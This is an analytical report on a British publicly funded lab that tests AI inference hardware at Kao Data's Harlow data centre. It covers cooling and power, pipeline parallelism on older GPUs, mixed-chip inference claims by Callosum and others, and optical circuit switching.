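A rack that beats the best commercial system today may not beat the best one a year later. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the cost would fall 3.6-fold in six months, the planned interval between two of the lab's racks. It would fall 1,000-fold in about two years and eight months, less time than Scaling Compute is due to run.

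Estimates of how fast token prices fall vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier work that found falls of between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Another study it cites put the yearly fall at 24.5-fold on one mathematics test and 3.2-fold on another.

Chips account for only a small part of this. Epoch AI calculates that NVIDIA's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 for 5.5 times the price, making it about 37 times as cost-effective. That is an improvement of about 1.5-fold a year over roughly nine years. If chips contribute 1.5-fold of the 13-fold fall, the remaining factor of nearly nine comes from other sources, including better models and software. The thousandfold fall in the cost of a given score would therefore not mean that ARIA had reached its target, which is for hardware.

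Better models don't necessarily reduce a new chip's advantage. If a new model needs a tenth of the computing to give the same answers, it could cost a tenth as much to run on both a commercial GPU and a start-up's chip, so the chip would keep its lead. Bramhavar wanted the programme's hardware to build on advances in algorithms in this way. The chip benefits less if the new model needs something the chip doesn't provide, as when a chip built for fast arithmetic has to run a mixture-of-experts model.

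Improvements to commercial systems are a more direct threat. Suppose that in April 2026 a start-up's rack had three times the throughput of a GB300 system. By September, a 1.6-fold gain from NVIDIA's software would have reduced that lead to 1.9-fold. NVIDIA's next system, Vera Rubin, first appeared in MLPerf results that month, with up to 3.7 times the throughput of the updated GB300 system, or about twice that of the start-up's rack. These are NVIDIA's best cases, and the start-up could still win on cost if its rack were cheap enough.

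A new chip usually takes years to reach customers. If commercial hardware becomes 1.5 times as cost-effective each year, a design three years from market has to be about 3.4 times as cost-effective as today's products to match those on sale when it arrives. Any result from the lab will therefore need to include a date and the exact hardware and software versions of the commercial system it is compared with. CommonAI would also have to repeat the tests of the commercial system for as long as buyers and investors rely on the comparison.

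## What the host data centre has to supply

Both systems in such a comparison need electricity, cooling and a network connection. Kao Data supplies these at the lab, so its building limits what CommonAI can test.

### What the landlord provides and what the tenant brings

A colocation operator takes electricity from the grid, lowers its voltage and distributes it to the racks. If the grid fails, batteries keep the computers running until generators start. The operator also removes the heat, guards the building and lets network companies bring in their fibre. The tenant supplies the servers, switches and software, and the engineers who understand them.

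Kao Data's *AI & HPC*, a sales page, lists three ways to rent space:

| What the tenant rents | Size | Power and cooling |
|---|---|---|
| Individual racks | A quarter of a rack upwards | 1–20 kW per rack |
| Private cage | About 34 racks or more | A mix of densities and cooling methods |
| Technology suite | 4,500 or 9,000 square feet | 1,100 or 2,200 kW in total, with up to 40 kW per air-cooled rack and more with liquid |

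If the lab has about five racks, it doesn't fit neatly into any of these options. Five racks are too few for a standard cage, and individual racks supply at most 20 kW each. A server with eight NVIDIA H100s can draw about 10 kW, so a 20 kW rack that also holds switches can power only one. CommonAI may have negotiated a custom arrangement.

Kao Data calls its power and cooling "concurrently maintainable", meaning technicians can service any part without switching off the computers. It also guarantees 100% uptime. Operators that offer such guarantees usually compensate customers after a failure, since no operator can rule one out. An experimental rack will probably crash far more often than the building loses power, but a steady supply still helps because engineers can then look for the fault in the new hardware.

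The host has to supply good network connections because ARIA wants outside users to run models on the racks. Kao Data offers direct links to the big cloud companies and is an approved partner of Jisc, which runs Britain's academic network. The closeness to London's internet exchanges that it also advertises hardly matters for a language model, because fifty kilometres of fibre adds a quarter of a millisecond each way, while the example accelerator takes 17.5 milliseconds for each token.

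### Why test in a working data centre

A prototype in a rack shares power and cooling with dozens of other parts, whose heat and vibration can disturb it. Optical components can be especially sensitive to both. On a bench, the prototype may have had ample power, open air around it and its designer nearby. Once it is in a rack, a technician who has never seen the design may have to replace whatever breaks.

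A data centre also shows whether customers could house the product. d-Matrix's *Scaling AI the Right Way* describes an inference rack that the chip company designed with air cooling and standard connections so that it would fit into existing buildings. Fewer data centres could install a faster machine that needed liquid cooling.

Kao Data has other tenants to protect, which restricts experiments. An operator will normally want proof of electrical safety and limits on weight, power and coolants before a machine comes in. Kao Data also simulates the airflow for each AI installation, which requires an estimate of the heat each rack will give off. That estimate may be poor for a prototype, and a redesign could mean repeating the simulation. Engineers also cannot cut the building's power or warm its cooling water to test a machine.

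A well-funded start-up can test its hardware both in data centres like its customers' and in its own facilities. Etched, a chip company that reports more than $1 billion in customer contracts, did both, according to its *Frontier inference clusters*. It built a data centre, a test house and a prototyping lab in San Jose so that engineers could work around the clock. Most of the British lab's partners will have less money, and they'll need to do the riskiest debugging before their hardware reaches Kao Data.

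Renting saves the lab money. BriefGlance's *Kao Data Taps Lamb for CEO in UK AI Infrastructure Push* (2026) says the company's planned 40 MW site in Greater Manchester will cost £350 million, or £8.75 million per megawatt. At that rate, a building for five 130 kW racks would cost about £5.7 million, and small buildings usually cost more per megawatt than large ones.

### Removing the heat

Nearly all the electricity that a rack draws turns into heat. The flow of air or water needed to remove that heat equals the rack's power divided by the product of the coolant's heat capacity per unit volume and its temperature rise. A litre of water absorbs about 4.18 kilojoules per degree, while a cubic metre of air, which is a thousand times the volume, absorbs only about 1.2.

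To cool a 100 kW rack, water that warms by 10°C has to flow at 100 ÷ (4.18 × 10), or about 2.4 litres a second. Air that warms by 15°C has to flow at 100 ÷ (1.2 × 15), or about 5.5 cubic metres a second. The last column below assumes that all the air enters through the front of a rack 60 centimetres wide and 2 metres high.

| Rack power | Water, warming by 10°C | Air, warming by 15°C | Air speed at the rack |
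|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kW | 0.5 litres/s | 1.1 m³/s | 0.9 m/s |
| 40 kW | 1.0 litres/s | 2.2 m³/s | 1.8 m/s |
| 100 kW | 2.4 litres/s | 5.5 m³/s | 4.6 m/s |
| 130 kW | 3.1 litres/s | 7.2 m³/s | 6.0 m/s |

In an air-cooled room, server fans pull cool air in at the front of the rack and blow hot air out at the back. Walls or doors enclose the hot aisle to keep the hot and cool air from mixing, and cooling units chill the hot air and return it. Fans become a problem as racks get denser because their power use rises roughly with the cube of the airflow. Raising the load in the same rack from 40 to 100 kW takes 2.5 times the airflow and about 16 times the fan power.

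*Direct-to-chip* cooling runs liquid through metal plates fixed to the hottest chips. A heat exchanger usually passes the heat to a separate water loop in the building, which carries it outside. Fans still cool the parts without plates, such as power supplies and network cards. If the plates removed 80% of the heat from a 130 kW rack, air would have to remove the other 26 kW, well below the 40 kW that Kao Data cools by air alone.

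The temperature of the cooling liquid also matters. NVIDIA designed its Vera Rubin NVL72 rack for liquid at 45°C, which is warmer than the air outside in Britain, so a data centre could cool the liquid without refrigeration. Kao Data's newest building has chillers, which can refrigerate the water to lower temperatures. They suit a prototype that has to stay cool, but they use electricity. A new chip that tolerates warm water could therefore save energy, though measurements at the rack would not include that saving.

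A room with both air and liquid cooling would suit CommonAI best. Kao Data's *Hype Cycle to Power Cycle* (2026) calls liquid cooling "a baseline requirement" for data halls, which is fair for the largest GPU systems, a market in which Kao Data sells space. The lab has different priorities. ARIA quotes Bramhavar as wanting to cut costs with "low-power compute" and better networks, and racks built this way may run well with air cooling. But CommonAI would need liquid cooling to run a Vera Rubin rack beside them for comparison, and it can't know what a future partner's hardware will need.

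### Power usage effectiveness

*Power usage effectiveness*, or PUE, is the total power a data centre draws divided by the power its computers use. At a PUE of 1.2, the building draws 120 kW to run a 100 kW rack. Most of the extra 20 kW usually goes to cooling, and some is lost as heat in transformers and batteries.

*Telehouse completes fossil fuel-free datacentre retrofit as £251m West 2 build begins* (Adshead, 2026) reports that refitting a London data centre cut its PUE from 1.74 to 1.27. For each megawatt of computing, overhead power fell from 740 kW to 270 kW and total power fell by 27%. In the earlier cost example, a PUE of 1.74 instead of 1.2 would raise the electricity cost from 28p to about 40p per million tokens.

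PUE is a poor measure of computer efficiency because it counts the power used by server fans as computing power. Suppose a 100 kW air-cooled rack uses 10 kW for its fans, and the building adds 20 kW. The total is 120 kW and the PUE is 1.2. If liquid cooling cuts the fans to 2 kW and the building still adds 20 kW, the total falls to 112 kW, but the PUE rises to 1.22. Tokens per unit of total energy would be a better measure for the lab.

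The PUE figure of 1.2 comes from Kao Data itself. Kao Data (2021) claimed it for the Harlow campus "even at partial loads", and the company's sales page repeats it without giving a measurement period. The company promises a contractual PUE for its newest building. That is somewhat better evidence, because missing the target should cost the company money.

The company also says that renewable sources supply 100% of its electricity. In Britain, such claims usually rest on contracts or certificates that match a customer's annual use with renewable generation. The computers still draw from the national grid, where gas-fired power stations may be running. Kao Data's backup generators burn hydrotreated vegetable oil, a diesel substitute. Trade reports such as Capacity Media's *Kao Data launches high-density AI data centre with liquid cooling in Harlow* repeat the renewable claim but add no measurements.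 Kao Data expects its newest building to be certified by BREEAM, an independent scheme that assesses buildings' environmental performance, but certification would not replace meter readings. The lab could publish readings of the power its racks draw and their share of the cooling.

### Kao Data and its Harlow campus

Kao Data started at Harlow, on the site of the laboratories where Charles Kao did his Nobel Prize-winning work on optical fibres. In Kao Data's *A long time ago in a place called Harlow…*, founder David Bloom recalls securing a power supply of 43 megavolt-amperes (MVA), roughly 43 MW, for the site in about 2012. An analyst predicted that selling it all would take 32 years.

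The first building, KLON-01, opened in 2018 and houses NVIDIA's Cambridge-1 supercomputer. KLON-02 followed in 2023. Kao Data (2025) announced the third, KLON-03, in March 2025, with 17.6 MW of capacity, racks of up to 130 kW, and air and liquid cooling in the same rooms. By comparison, Computer Weekly's *Kao Data expands Harlow datacentre campus by opening second 10MW facility* reports that KLON-02 has room for 1,800 racks, an average of less than 6 kW each. At 130 kW each, about 135 racks would use all of KLON-03's power.

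Besides its Slough site, Kao Data has one at Northolt, also west of London, which it says is fully let. The company says its whole portfolio totals more than 237 MW, including data centres that are only planned.

Sources disagree about the size of the first two Harlow buildings. BeBeez's *Nebius signs 22MW capacity agreement with Kao Data in the UK* (2026) gives 10 MW each, while the 2021 white paper gives 8.8 MW for KLON-01. The smaller figure looks right for computing power. In Data Centre Magazine's *Nebius deal marks significant moment for Harlow campus* (2026), chief executive Spencer Lamb says that KLON-03 has double the capacity of the earlier buildings, and its 17.6 MW is twice 8.8 MW. The three buildings would then provide 35.2 MW for computers and, at a PUE of 1.2, draw about 42 MW, just within the original supply. If the first two were 10 MW each, the three would draw about 45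 MW, which exceeds that supply.

### The Nebius contract and the room left for the lab

In June 2026, the AI cloud company Nebius agreed to take 22 MW at Harlow for ten years, just over 60% of that 35.2 MW. It will run NVIDIA GPUs there, partly for a service that lets businesses use open models. The contract exceeds KLON-03's capacity, so at least 4.4 MW has to go in an older building, and Bloom confirms that Nebius is using two buildings. By August, Nebius was installing its hardware.

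Bloom wrote that the contract left the original 43 MVA "fully contracted", 14 years after the purchase. On paper, Harlow therefore had no spare capacity four months before Kao Data announced the lab. The company plans two more buildings there, which will presumably need a larger supply.

This doesn't rule Harlow out. Even five racks at 130 kW each would need 0.65 MW, less than 2% of the campus's electricity capacity for computing equipment. CommonAI might have reserved space before June, or it could rent from a company that already has some. ServerChoice, Kao Data's partner for small customers, normally places individual racks in KLON-01.

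Kao Data does not appear to have said which building houses the lab, so how well the building suits the lab is a guess. KLON-03 could power and cool a current commercial rack and almost any rack the lab is likely to build. KLON-01 could support older GPUs and low-power prototypes at up to 40 kW a rack if the lab had space in a suite or cage. If CommonAI used individual racks limited to 20 kW, it would have to spread a large system across several of them, and the longer cables would slightly delay each message between chips.

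The government's science department, DSIT, is looking for a much bigger host for its own mixed-hardware supercomputer. Its *Expression of interest AIRR heterogeneous supercomputer host site selection* asks for up to 10 MW by early 2028 and 20 to 30 MW in the financial year 2029/30. The first phase could use about 15 times as much power as five of the densest racks at Harlow.

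## Running models on older GPUs and on mixed chips

The lab's first two clusters use chips that already exist. In Cluster 1, CommonAI and Quettaflop AI are testing whether cheap or older GPUs can do useful inference if each runs only part of a model. In Cluster 2, CommonAI and the start-up Callosum are combining different kinds of accelerator and giving each the work that suits it.

Neither cluster appears to have a public hardware list, completion date or measurements. Less is known about Cluster 1. ARIA names Quettaflop AI as its technology partner but gives no other information about the company, which was not among the inaugural partners ARIA listed in June. Outsiders can therefore judge Cluster 1 only by how its method, *pipeline parallelism*, works in general.

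### Dividing a model among GPUs

If each GPU had enough memory for a whole model, the operator could put a copy on each and divide the users among them. NVIDIA calls this data parallelism and notes that the copies don't need to communicate. Older GPUs usually have too little memory for this. A model with 70 billion one-byte weights needs 70 gigabytes, while NVIDIA's V100, from 2017, has at most 32.

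*Tensor parallelism*, used in the earlier example of eight accelerators, splits every layer among the GPUs, so they all work on the same token at once. In pipeline parallelism, each GPU holds a block of consecutive layers. With 80 layers and eight GPUs, the first GPU runs layers 1 to 10 and passes its results to the second, which runs layers 11 to 20, and so on. The last GPU produces the token, which returns to the first GPU as input for the next token.

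A pipeline sends far less data over the network than tensor parallelism does. In a pipeline running Llama 3 70B, one GPU passes the next 8,192 two-byte numbers per token, or about 16 kilobytes. Eight GPUs make seven of these hand-offs, a total of 115 kilobytes. By Erdil's count, tensor parallelism needs 320 exchanges of partial results per token. Each exchange moves about 115 kilobytes among the eight GPUs, for a total of 37 megabytes, or 320 times as much as the pipeline.

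Expensive AI servers have high-speed links for this traffic, but cheap GPUs often communicate through a server's ordinary expansion slots. *SiPipe* (2025) reports that even with good links, tensor parallelism hits a communication bottleneck beyond four to eight GPUs. Large systems therefore often use tensor parallelism inside each stage of a pipeline. Prime Intellect, which wants to run models on GPUs in scattered locations, considers pipelines the best fit for slow networks because they require so little communication.

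### Keeping the pipeline full

A token occupies only one GPU at a time, so with a single user the other seven wait. To keep them busy, the operator sends in more batches. While the second GPU works on the first batch, the first GPU starts on the second batch. With S stages and M batches, the last batch leaves the pipeline after M + S − 1 steps, and each GPU works during M of them. The idle fraction is therefore

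(S − 1) / (M + S − 1).

Each stage of an eight-stage pipeline is idle 88% of the time with one batch, 47% with eight and about 18% with 32. With 16 stages and 32 batches, each stage is idle 32% of the time.

This formula assumes that the pipeline starts and ends empty. In a busy service, each batch returns to the first GPU for its next token, and new requests replace finished ones. Eight equal batches can then keep eight GPUs busy almost all the time. The remaining losses come mostly from uneven stages, because the slowest stage limits the speed of the whole pipeline. If one GPU is half as fast as the others but holds as many layers, the pipeline runs at half speed. An operator with second-hand GPUs of different types can reduce this loss by giving the slower ones fewer layers. A pipeline also stops when any of its GPUs fails. If each of the eight works 99% of the time, all eight work together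 only 92% of the time.

Pipelining can speed up prefill even for a single user, because the whole prompt is available from the start and software can split it into pieces. The first GPU can work on the second piece while the second GPU works on the first. LMSYS's *Pipeline Parallelism in SGLang* (2026) reports a test of this method with the model DeepSeek-V3.1 on NVIDIA's H20 GPUs. A pipeline of four stages, each with eight GPUs, had 3.31 times the prefill throughput of a single group of eight, or 83% of the ideal fourfold gain.

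### Total output and one user's speed

This shortcut doesn't work for decode, because each token depends on the one before. Suppose an older GPU reads 1 terabyte a second, performs 100 trillion operations a second, has 32 gigabytes of memory and draws 300 watts, all close to the V100's figures. Eight of them share the 70-billion-parameter model. Each link carries 16 gigabytes a second, and every exchange or hand-off adds 50 microseconds.

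In a pipeline, each GPU takes 8.75 milliseconds to read its eighth of the weights. The eight GPUs work one after another, so a token takes 70 milliseconds, and one user gets 14 tokens a second. Adding GPUs would not make a token faster, because each GPU would hold fewer layers but the token would still pass through all 80. The table compares this pipeline with tensor parallelism on the same GPUs, for short texts.

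| Users | Tensor: tokens/s each | Tensor: total tokens/s | Pipeline: tokens/s each | Pipeline: total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | 14 | 14 |
| 8 | 37 | 300 | 14 | 110 |
| 100 | 16 | 1,600 | 14 | 1,400 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 14 | 5,700 |

With few users, tensor parallelism gives faster answers and more total output than the pipeline, even over these slow links. It reads the weights once for everyone, whereas each GPU in the pipeline reads its share again for every batch. But its traffic grows with the number of users, and at 400 users communication takes about two-thirds of the time. Above roughly 120 users, the pipeline is better on both measures. Cluster 1 therefore needs many simultaneous users to perform well.

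SemiAnalysis' *Pipeline parallelism* calls the method "a capacity technique before it is a speed technique" for the largest models. A pipeline can still be fast if each chip reads its weights very quickly. *SHIP* (2026) describes how the chip company Groq built pipelines from chips that keep the weights in *SRAM*, a small and very fast memory on the chip. The model has to be spread across a great many chips, but Groq's service handled hundreds of billions of tokens a day with low delays. A pipeline of older GPUs has the same layout but is slower because the GPUs have a fraction of the memory speed.

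### When electricity cancels the low price

The newer accelerator from the earlier examples produces up to 7,100 tokens a second on short texts. If it draws 700 watts, as an H100 can, it uses about 0.1 joules per token. The pipeline of older GPUs draws 2,400 watts to produce 5,700 tokens a second, or 0.42 joules per token. Matching the newer accelerator's output would take about ten older GPUs, drawing a total of 3,000 watts.

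The older GPUs' extra 2.3 kilowatts would cost about £33,000 over four years. Over that period, each kilowatt of computing costs about £8,400 in electricity, at 20p per kilowatt-hour and a PUE of 1.2, and £6,000 in colocation rent, at the £1,500 per kilowatt a year assumed earlier. If the newer accelerator cost £25,000, the older GPUs would be more expensive overall even if they were free.

The result depends on where the GPUs run. An owner with spare space and no rent to pay could break even at about £570 per older GPU, or £2,000 if electricity also cost only 5p. Both figures exclude the cost of servers, and ten older GPUs need more servers than one new accelerator. The figures also don't account for speed, and each user of the older GPUs gets 14 tokens a second instead of 57.

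Some cheap GPUs are recent consumer cards, which can do much more arithmetic per watt than a V100. Their main drawbacks for this work are small memory and slow links, which a pipeline handles well. ARIA's description covers both "lower-cost commodity" and older hardware, so the economics of Cluster 1 depend heavily on which GPUs CommonAI chose. Recent consumer cards look like the better choice in a data centre that charges by the kilowatt.

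Per watt, the newer accelerator does 4.3 times as much arithmetic as the older GPU but reads only 1.7 times as much data from memory. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) captures such differences by comparing chips on memory and communication as well as arithmetic. The differences also suggest splitting the work, with prefill on new chips and part of decode on old ones. Gimlet Labs, an American company, sells software for running models on mixed chips. In TWIML AI's *Scaling Agentic Inference Across Heterogeneous Compute with Zain Asgar* (2025), Gimlet's chief executive describes spreading agents' work over H100s, older GPUs and ordinary processors to lower the cost.

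### Splitting prefill from decode

Cluster 2 is based on this idea of matching work to chips. Since prefill mostly needs fast arithmetic and decode mostly needs fast memory, an operator can run them on different hardware. One chip processes the prompt and builds the KV cache, and another receives the cache and writes the answer.

Moving the cache takes little time if the network is fast. A 400-gigabit connection carries 50 gigabytes a second, so the 3.3-gigabyte cache from the earlier 10,000-token prompt takes 0.07 seconds to move, compared with 1.4 seconds for the prefill. The system can do most of the transfer during the prefill by sending each layer's keys and values while it computes the next layer.

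Agent sessions are harder to split between chips because the prefill chip needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In Zhu and colleagues' median call, it needs those of 119,000 earlier tokens to process 875 new ones. If only the decode chip has them, moving the 39 gigabytes takes 0.8 seconds, twice as long as the prefill itself. To avoid the transfer, the operator can keep a second copy next to the prefill chip, which uses a lot of memory, or let the decode chip process short additions. If the chips come from different makers, the software may also have to convert the number format or memory layout of the cached keys and values.

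A split system also needs the right ratio of prefill to decode chips. Suppose every prompt has 10,000 tokens and each decode accelerator generates 730 tokens a second across 32 users. If answers average 500 tokens, the operator needs two prefill accelerators for each decode accelerator. If they average 2,000 tokens, it needs two decode accelerators for each prefill accelerator. An operator with identical GPUs can reassign them between prefill and decode during the day. Specialised chips would sit idle whenever the ratio was wrong, which could cancel their savings.

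Engineers can divide the work even more finely. *MegaScale-Infer* (2025) splits each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, putting attention on one group of chips and the experts on another. Small batches move back and forth between the groups, so one group works on one batch while the other works on the next. Each group can use the hardware that suits it. Data must pass between the groups at least twice in every layer, so this design needs a much faster network than a split between prefill and decode.

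### Sending different agents to different chips

Callosum, co-founded by Danyal Akarca and Jascha Achterberg, makes software that breaks a job into smaller tasks and sends each to a suitable model on a suitable chip. A planning step might go to a large model on one accelerator and a simple search to a small model on another. AI Engineer's *Scaling the Next Paradigm of Heterogeneous Intelligence* (2026), the conference page for a talk by a Callosum engineer, lists the chip makers Cerebras and Rebellions among the company's partners. Neither Callosum nor ARIA appears to have said whether Cluster 2 includes chips from Cerebras or Rebellions.

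In the talk, Bertagnoli (2026) described a test on OOLONG, a benchmark of questions about long texts. Callosum put the text in a file instead of the prompt. A coding agent searched the file and passed extracts to further agents, which could do the same. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had developed this method with a single model, but Callosum varied the models and chips according to the extract. Its software first chose these using hand-written rules, but it now estimates how hard a task is and predicts the best model and hardware.

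Callosum also tested its system on finding information on websites by sight. The company gave easy steps, such as zooming in, to a small open model and the rest to a larger one. Bertagnoli reported that the system beat GPT-5.2 by 18% and Gemini 2.5 by 25% on the benchmark.

Two more sets of claims appeared when Callosum raised $100 million in August 2026. Dina (2026), in *Callosum raises $100m to make AI workloads cheaper*, reports the company's figures for complex agent work. *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* (2026) gives figures from Atomico, the lead investor, and notes that no third party produced them.

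| Task | Callosum's system | Compared with | Speed | Cost | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long texts (OOLONG) | Several models, Cerebras chips | GPT-5.2 | 5 times | One-seventh | Bertagnoli |
| Long texts (OOLONG) | Several models, SambaNova chips | GPT-5.2 | 3 times | One-twelfth | Bertagnoli |
| Web navigation | Small open model plus a GPT model | GPT model alone | 3 times | 27% | Bertagnoli |
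| Financial services | With Cerebras | One leading model, conventional hardware | 4 times | 30% | *Callosum Raises a $100 Million Seed Led by Atomico* |
| Complex agent work | Not specified | Conventional GPU system | 7 times | 25% | Dina |

The web-navigation figures are at least consistent with each other. Bertagnoli said the simple steps became 11 times faster and 43 times cheaper. If the other steps stayed the same, the threefold overall speed-up implies that the simple steps originally took 73% of the time, and the overall saving implies that they accounted for 75% of the cost. These shares are plausible and nearly equal.

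But none of the comparisons isolates the effect of mixed hardware. On OOLONG, Callosum changed the models, the chips and some of the method together. Even on ordinary GPUs, a small open model would probably have been much cheaper than GPT-5.2, whose price includes its maker's profit. Bertagnoli attributed the web-navigation gains to the choice of model and mentioned no special chips. The results support the claim that a good mixture of models can be cheaper than one large model, but there is little evidence of how much a mixture of chips adds.

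Dina lists ARIA among the backers of Callosum's first funding round and reports that the government's Sovereign AI Unit bought shares in the company in April. Bertagnoli said that ARIA had awarded Callosum a grant of "3 million" (currency not stated) to run what the company calls Britain's first co-located cluster of mixed hardware. ARIA also pays for the lab that will test Callosum's claims, so outsiders will want to see the full results and the settings used in the tests.

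### The promised scaling law

In June 2026, ARIA wrote that Callosum would "establish a new inference scaling law" in the lab. A *scaling law* is a formula that predicts how much a result improves as resources grow. The best-known ones predict how a language model's errors fall with more parameters, training data and computing. Researchers find these laws by measuring systems of many sizes, then check them by predicting the result for a new size. ARIA gave no formula for Callosum's law and didn't name the quantities it would relate.

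Callosum's theory is public. Artis, Akarca and Achterberg (2026), in *The Principle of Maximum Heterogeneity Optimises Productivity in Distributed Production Systems*, model a group of *agents*, which can stand for workers, brain cells, species or chips. All possible skills lie on a circle. Each agent has a bell-shaped curve of ability around one point on it, and a narrower curve means a more specialised agent. If w_i is the curve for agent i and Q_ij is the strength of its link with agent j, the group's total output is

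W = Σ_i (w_i + Σ_{j≠i} Q_ij w_j).

A task is another curve on the same circle, showing how much of each skill the task needs. A computer adjusts the agents' positions and widths until their combined output covers the task as well as possible.

In these simulations, the best group usually contains different specialists. The paper concludes that any such system will become more varied as it improves, up to a limit set by the variety of the work. A service that does only one kind of task would therefore gain little from mixed chips, even in theory. Bertagnoli's summary that mixed systems win "under any reasonable amount of constraints" makes this limit easy to overlook.

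This model doesn't closely describe a rack of accelerators. In one of the paper's examples, all the agents have links of full strength, and N connected agents produce N times as much as they would separately, so eight would produce 64 times as much as one. Eight connected accelerators can't do 64 times the arithmetic of one, and the earlier sections showed that communication usually slows them down. The model allows weaker links, or negative ones that reduce output, but someone would have to measure their values for real chips. The theory gives a reason to expect gains from variety, but it doesn't estimate how large they would be in a data centre.

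The lab could supply that estimate by measuring cost and accuracy as it adds tasks, models and types of chip. No such measurements seem to be public so far. Callosum describes its product on its home page but gives no results from Cluster 2. The published speed and cost ratios are single points rather than the curve required for a scaling law.

ARIA promised a comparison between Callosum's method and "single-model approaches", but Callosum could win that comparison on ordinary GPUs by choosing its models well. To measure the benefit of mixed hardware, CommonAI would have to run the same agents and models twice, once on identical GPUs and once on mixed chips with the same budget.

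### What customers can already buy

In August 2026, two months after ARIA announced its inaugural partners, NVIDIA put its own mixed system into full production, which made mixed hardware harder to see as an alternative to the mainstream. *NVIDIA puts Vera Rubin into production for AI inference* (Mitchell, 2026) describes how the system pairs the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack of GPUs, with Groq 3 LPX, a rack that can hold 256 Groq accelerators. The GPUs process the long context, and the Groq chips handle the part of decode where delays matter most. Nebius, the largest known tenant at Kao Data's Harlow campus, was the first AI cloud company to adopt the Groq racks, though it doesn't appear to have said where it will install them.

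NVIDIA reported that Gemma 4 31B ran at 3,400 tokens a second with contexts of 100,000 tokens in a benchmark by Artificial Analysis, four times as fast as the nearest alternative. If the system read all 31 billion weights for each token at one byte each, it would need 105 terabytes a second of bandwidth, about 26 times what the example accelerator has. A system with many fast-memory chips can plausibly reach 3,400 tokens a second, especially with speculative decoding. Buyers would also need to know how many users the racks can serve at that speed and at what cost.

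Other companies combine chips from more than one maker. *Cerebras launches disaggregated inference* (Talpade, 2026) announced in November that Cerebras had put a system into production with AMD's GPUs for prefill and its own very large chips for decode. Cerebras claims five times as many tokens per megawatt at the same speed, apparently compared with using its own chips for both phases. If moving prefill to other chips produced the whole gain, prefill must have used at least 80% of the original system's power. Prefill might use nearly that much for agents with long prompts and short answers, but it would not for a chatbot that writes long answers.

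Gimlet also offers a mix of chips, with software that divides the work between GPUs and Cerebras chips, according to *Gimlet & Cerebras to deliver AI inference at speed* (Lagonsin, 2026). Some private customers already use it. The company aims for up to 3,000 tokens a second and plans 100 megawatts of Cerebras-powered capacity, more than 150 times the power of five of the densest racks at Harlow.

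Companies already sell systems that mix chips, so showing that mixed hardware works would not be a new result for Cluster 2. Comparing it only with identical GPUs would also be out of date. CommonAI should compare Cluster 2 with the NVIDIA and Groq system or the Cerebras and AMD one, if it can get access to either.

### What an open cluster could add

The commercial systems don't serve small chip makers well. NVIDIA chose Groq's chips for its own rack, and Cerebras chose AMD's GPUs. A start-up with a good decode chip has to persuade one of these companies to include it or write all the connecting software itself. NVIDIA lets customers attach their own chips through its NVLink Fusion technology, but those customers then depend on NVIDIA's networking, rack designs and management software.

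An open cluster's operators could publish that connecting software, including the code that converts a KV cache from one maker's format to another's and the code that decides which chip gets which task. The next start-up would then have to write only the part for its own chip. Buyers could replace one maker's accelerator with another's and see what changed, which would help them negotiate prices. These benefits would remain even if Cluster 2 turned out slower than NVIDIA's system.

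It's unclear how much of this Cluster 2 will deliver. Callosum sells access to its software, and ARIA hasn't said whether the company will release any of it. IT Brief UK reported that CommonAI promised open benchmarks when it received its grant, so the measurements are more likely to become public than the code. Sequrity.AI, which was to help with the benchmarks, was on ARIA's list of partners in June but no longer appeared on the page in November.

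An independent lab could also publish results that a vendor would rather omit, such as how often specialised chips sit idle when the mix of requests changes, or how many engineer-months it takes to add a new one. If a mixed rack saves 30% of the computing cost but needs a team of specialists to keep it running, only large operators would benefit. The same measurements would help Cluster 1, where the reliability of eight or more old GPUs in a chain is harder to find out than their purchase price.

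## Connecting chips with fast optical switches

Both of these clusters depend on the network between their chips, and Cluster 3 replaces that network with an optical one. The cluster's technology partner is Oriole Networks, a 2023 spin-out from University College London (UCL). Oriole's system, PRISM, carries data between GPUs as light, without electronic switches. The GPUs still do the arithmetic, whereas Lumai's hardware in Cluster 4 computes with light.

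ARIA wants the cluster, which will combine PRISM with AMD's GPUs and processors, to "validate performance and integration". In June, Oriole Networks was still "set to deploy" PRISM in the lab, according to its *Oriole to Deploy World’s First AI System with Pure Photonic Network*, although the headline of The Next Web's *Oriole deploys first pure photonic AI network, claims 81% cut* (2026) suggests it was already running. Neither the number of GPUs nor any results appear to be public.

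### Packet switches and circuit switches

Data-centre networks normally send data in *packets*, short blocks that each start with a header containing the destination. The packets travel along optical fibres as light. *Optical networking within the Lightwave Energy-Efficient Datacenter project* (Mellette, Forencich and colleagues, 2020) describes how they pass through an electronic *packet switch*, which can't work with light. A transceiver first turns the light into an electrical signal. The switch then stores the packet in a queue, reads its header and passes it to the right output, where another transceiver turns it back into light.

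Broadcom's fastest switch takes 250 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) to handle a packet, according to Oriole's chief executive, James Regan, in Fierce Network's *Oriole Networks pushes pure photonic networking for AI data centers*. Large clusters have several tiers of switches, so a packet may pass through three switches, which takes 750 nanoseconds, or longer if other packets need the same output. The equipment also uses a lot of power. *RAMP* (Ottino, Benjamin and Zervas, 2022), which describes a UCL design that preceded PRISM, lists 404 watts for a 40-port NVIDIA switch and 4.35 watts for each transceiver. Its co-author Georgios Zervas later co-founded Oriole.

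An optical *circuit switch* opens a path for light from one port to another, and the data passes through without being converted to an electrical signal. The switch needs no transceivers of its own, and it can carry faster signals when the machines at either end are upgraded. But it can't store a packet or read a header, so a separate controller has to choose the path in advance, and the sender has to transmit while that path is open.

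### Why switching time matters

A link carries no data while the switch changes its path. Sending one megabyte at 400 gigabits a second takes 20 microseconds. If the path changes after every megabyte and each change takes 10 milliseconds, the link carries data 0.2% of the time. If each change takes 100 nanoseconds, it carries data 99.5% of the time.

The table repeats this calculation for two other transfers from the earlier examples: the 16 kilobytes that represent a single token between two layers of Llama 3 70B, and the 3.3-gigabyte KV cache of a 10,000-token prompt.

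| Time to change path | 16 kilobytes | 1 megabyte | 3.3 gigabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 milliseconds | 0.003% | 0.2% | 87% |
| 300 microseconds | 0.1% | 6% | 99.5% |
| 20 microseconds | 1.6% | 50% | Over 99.9% |
| 100 nanoseconds | 77% | 99.5% | Over 99.9% |
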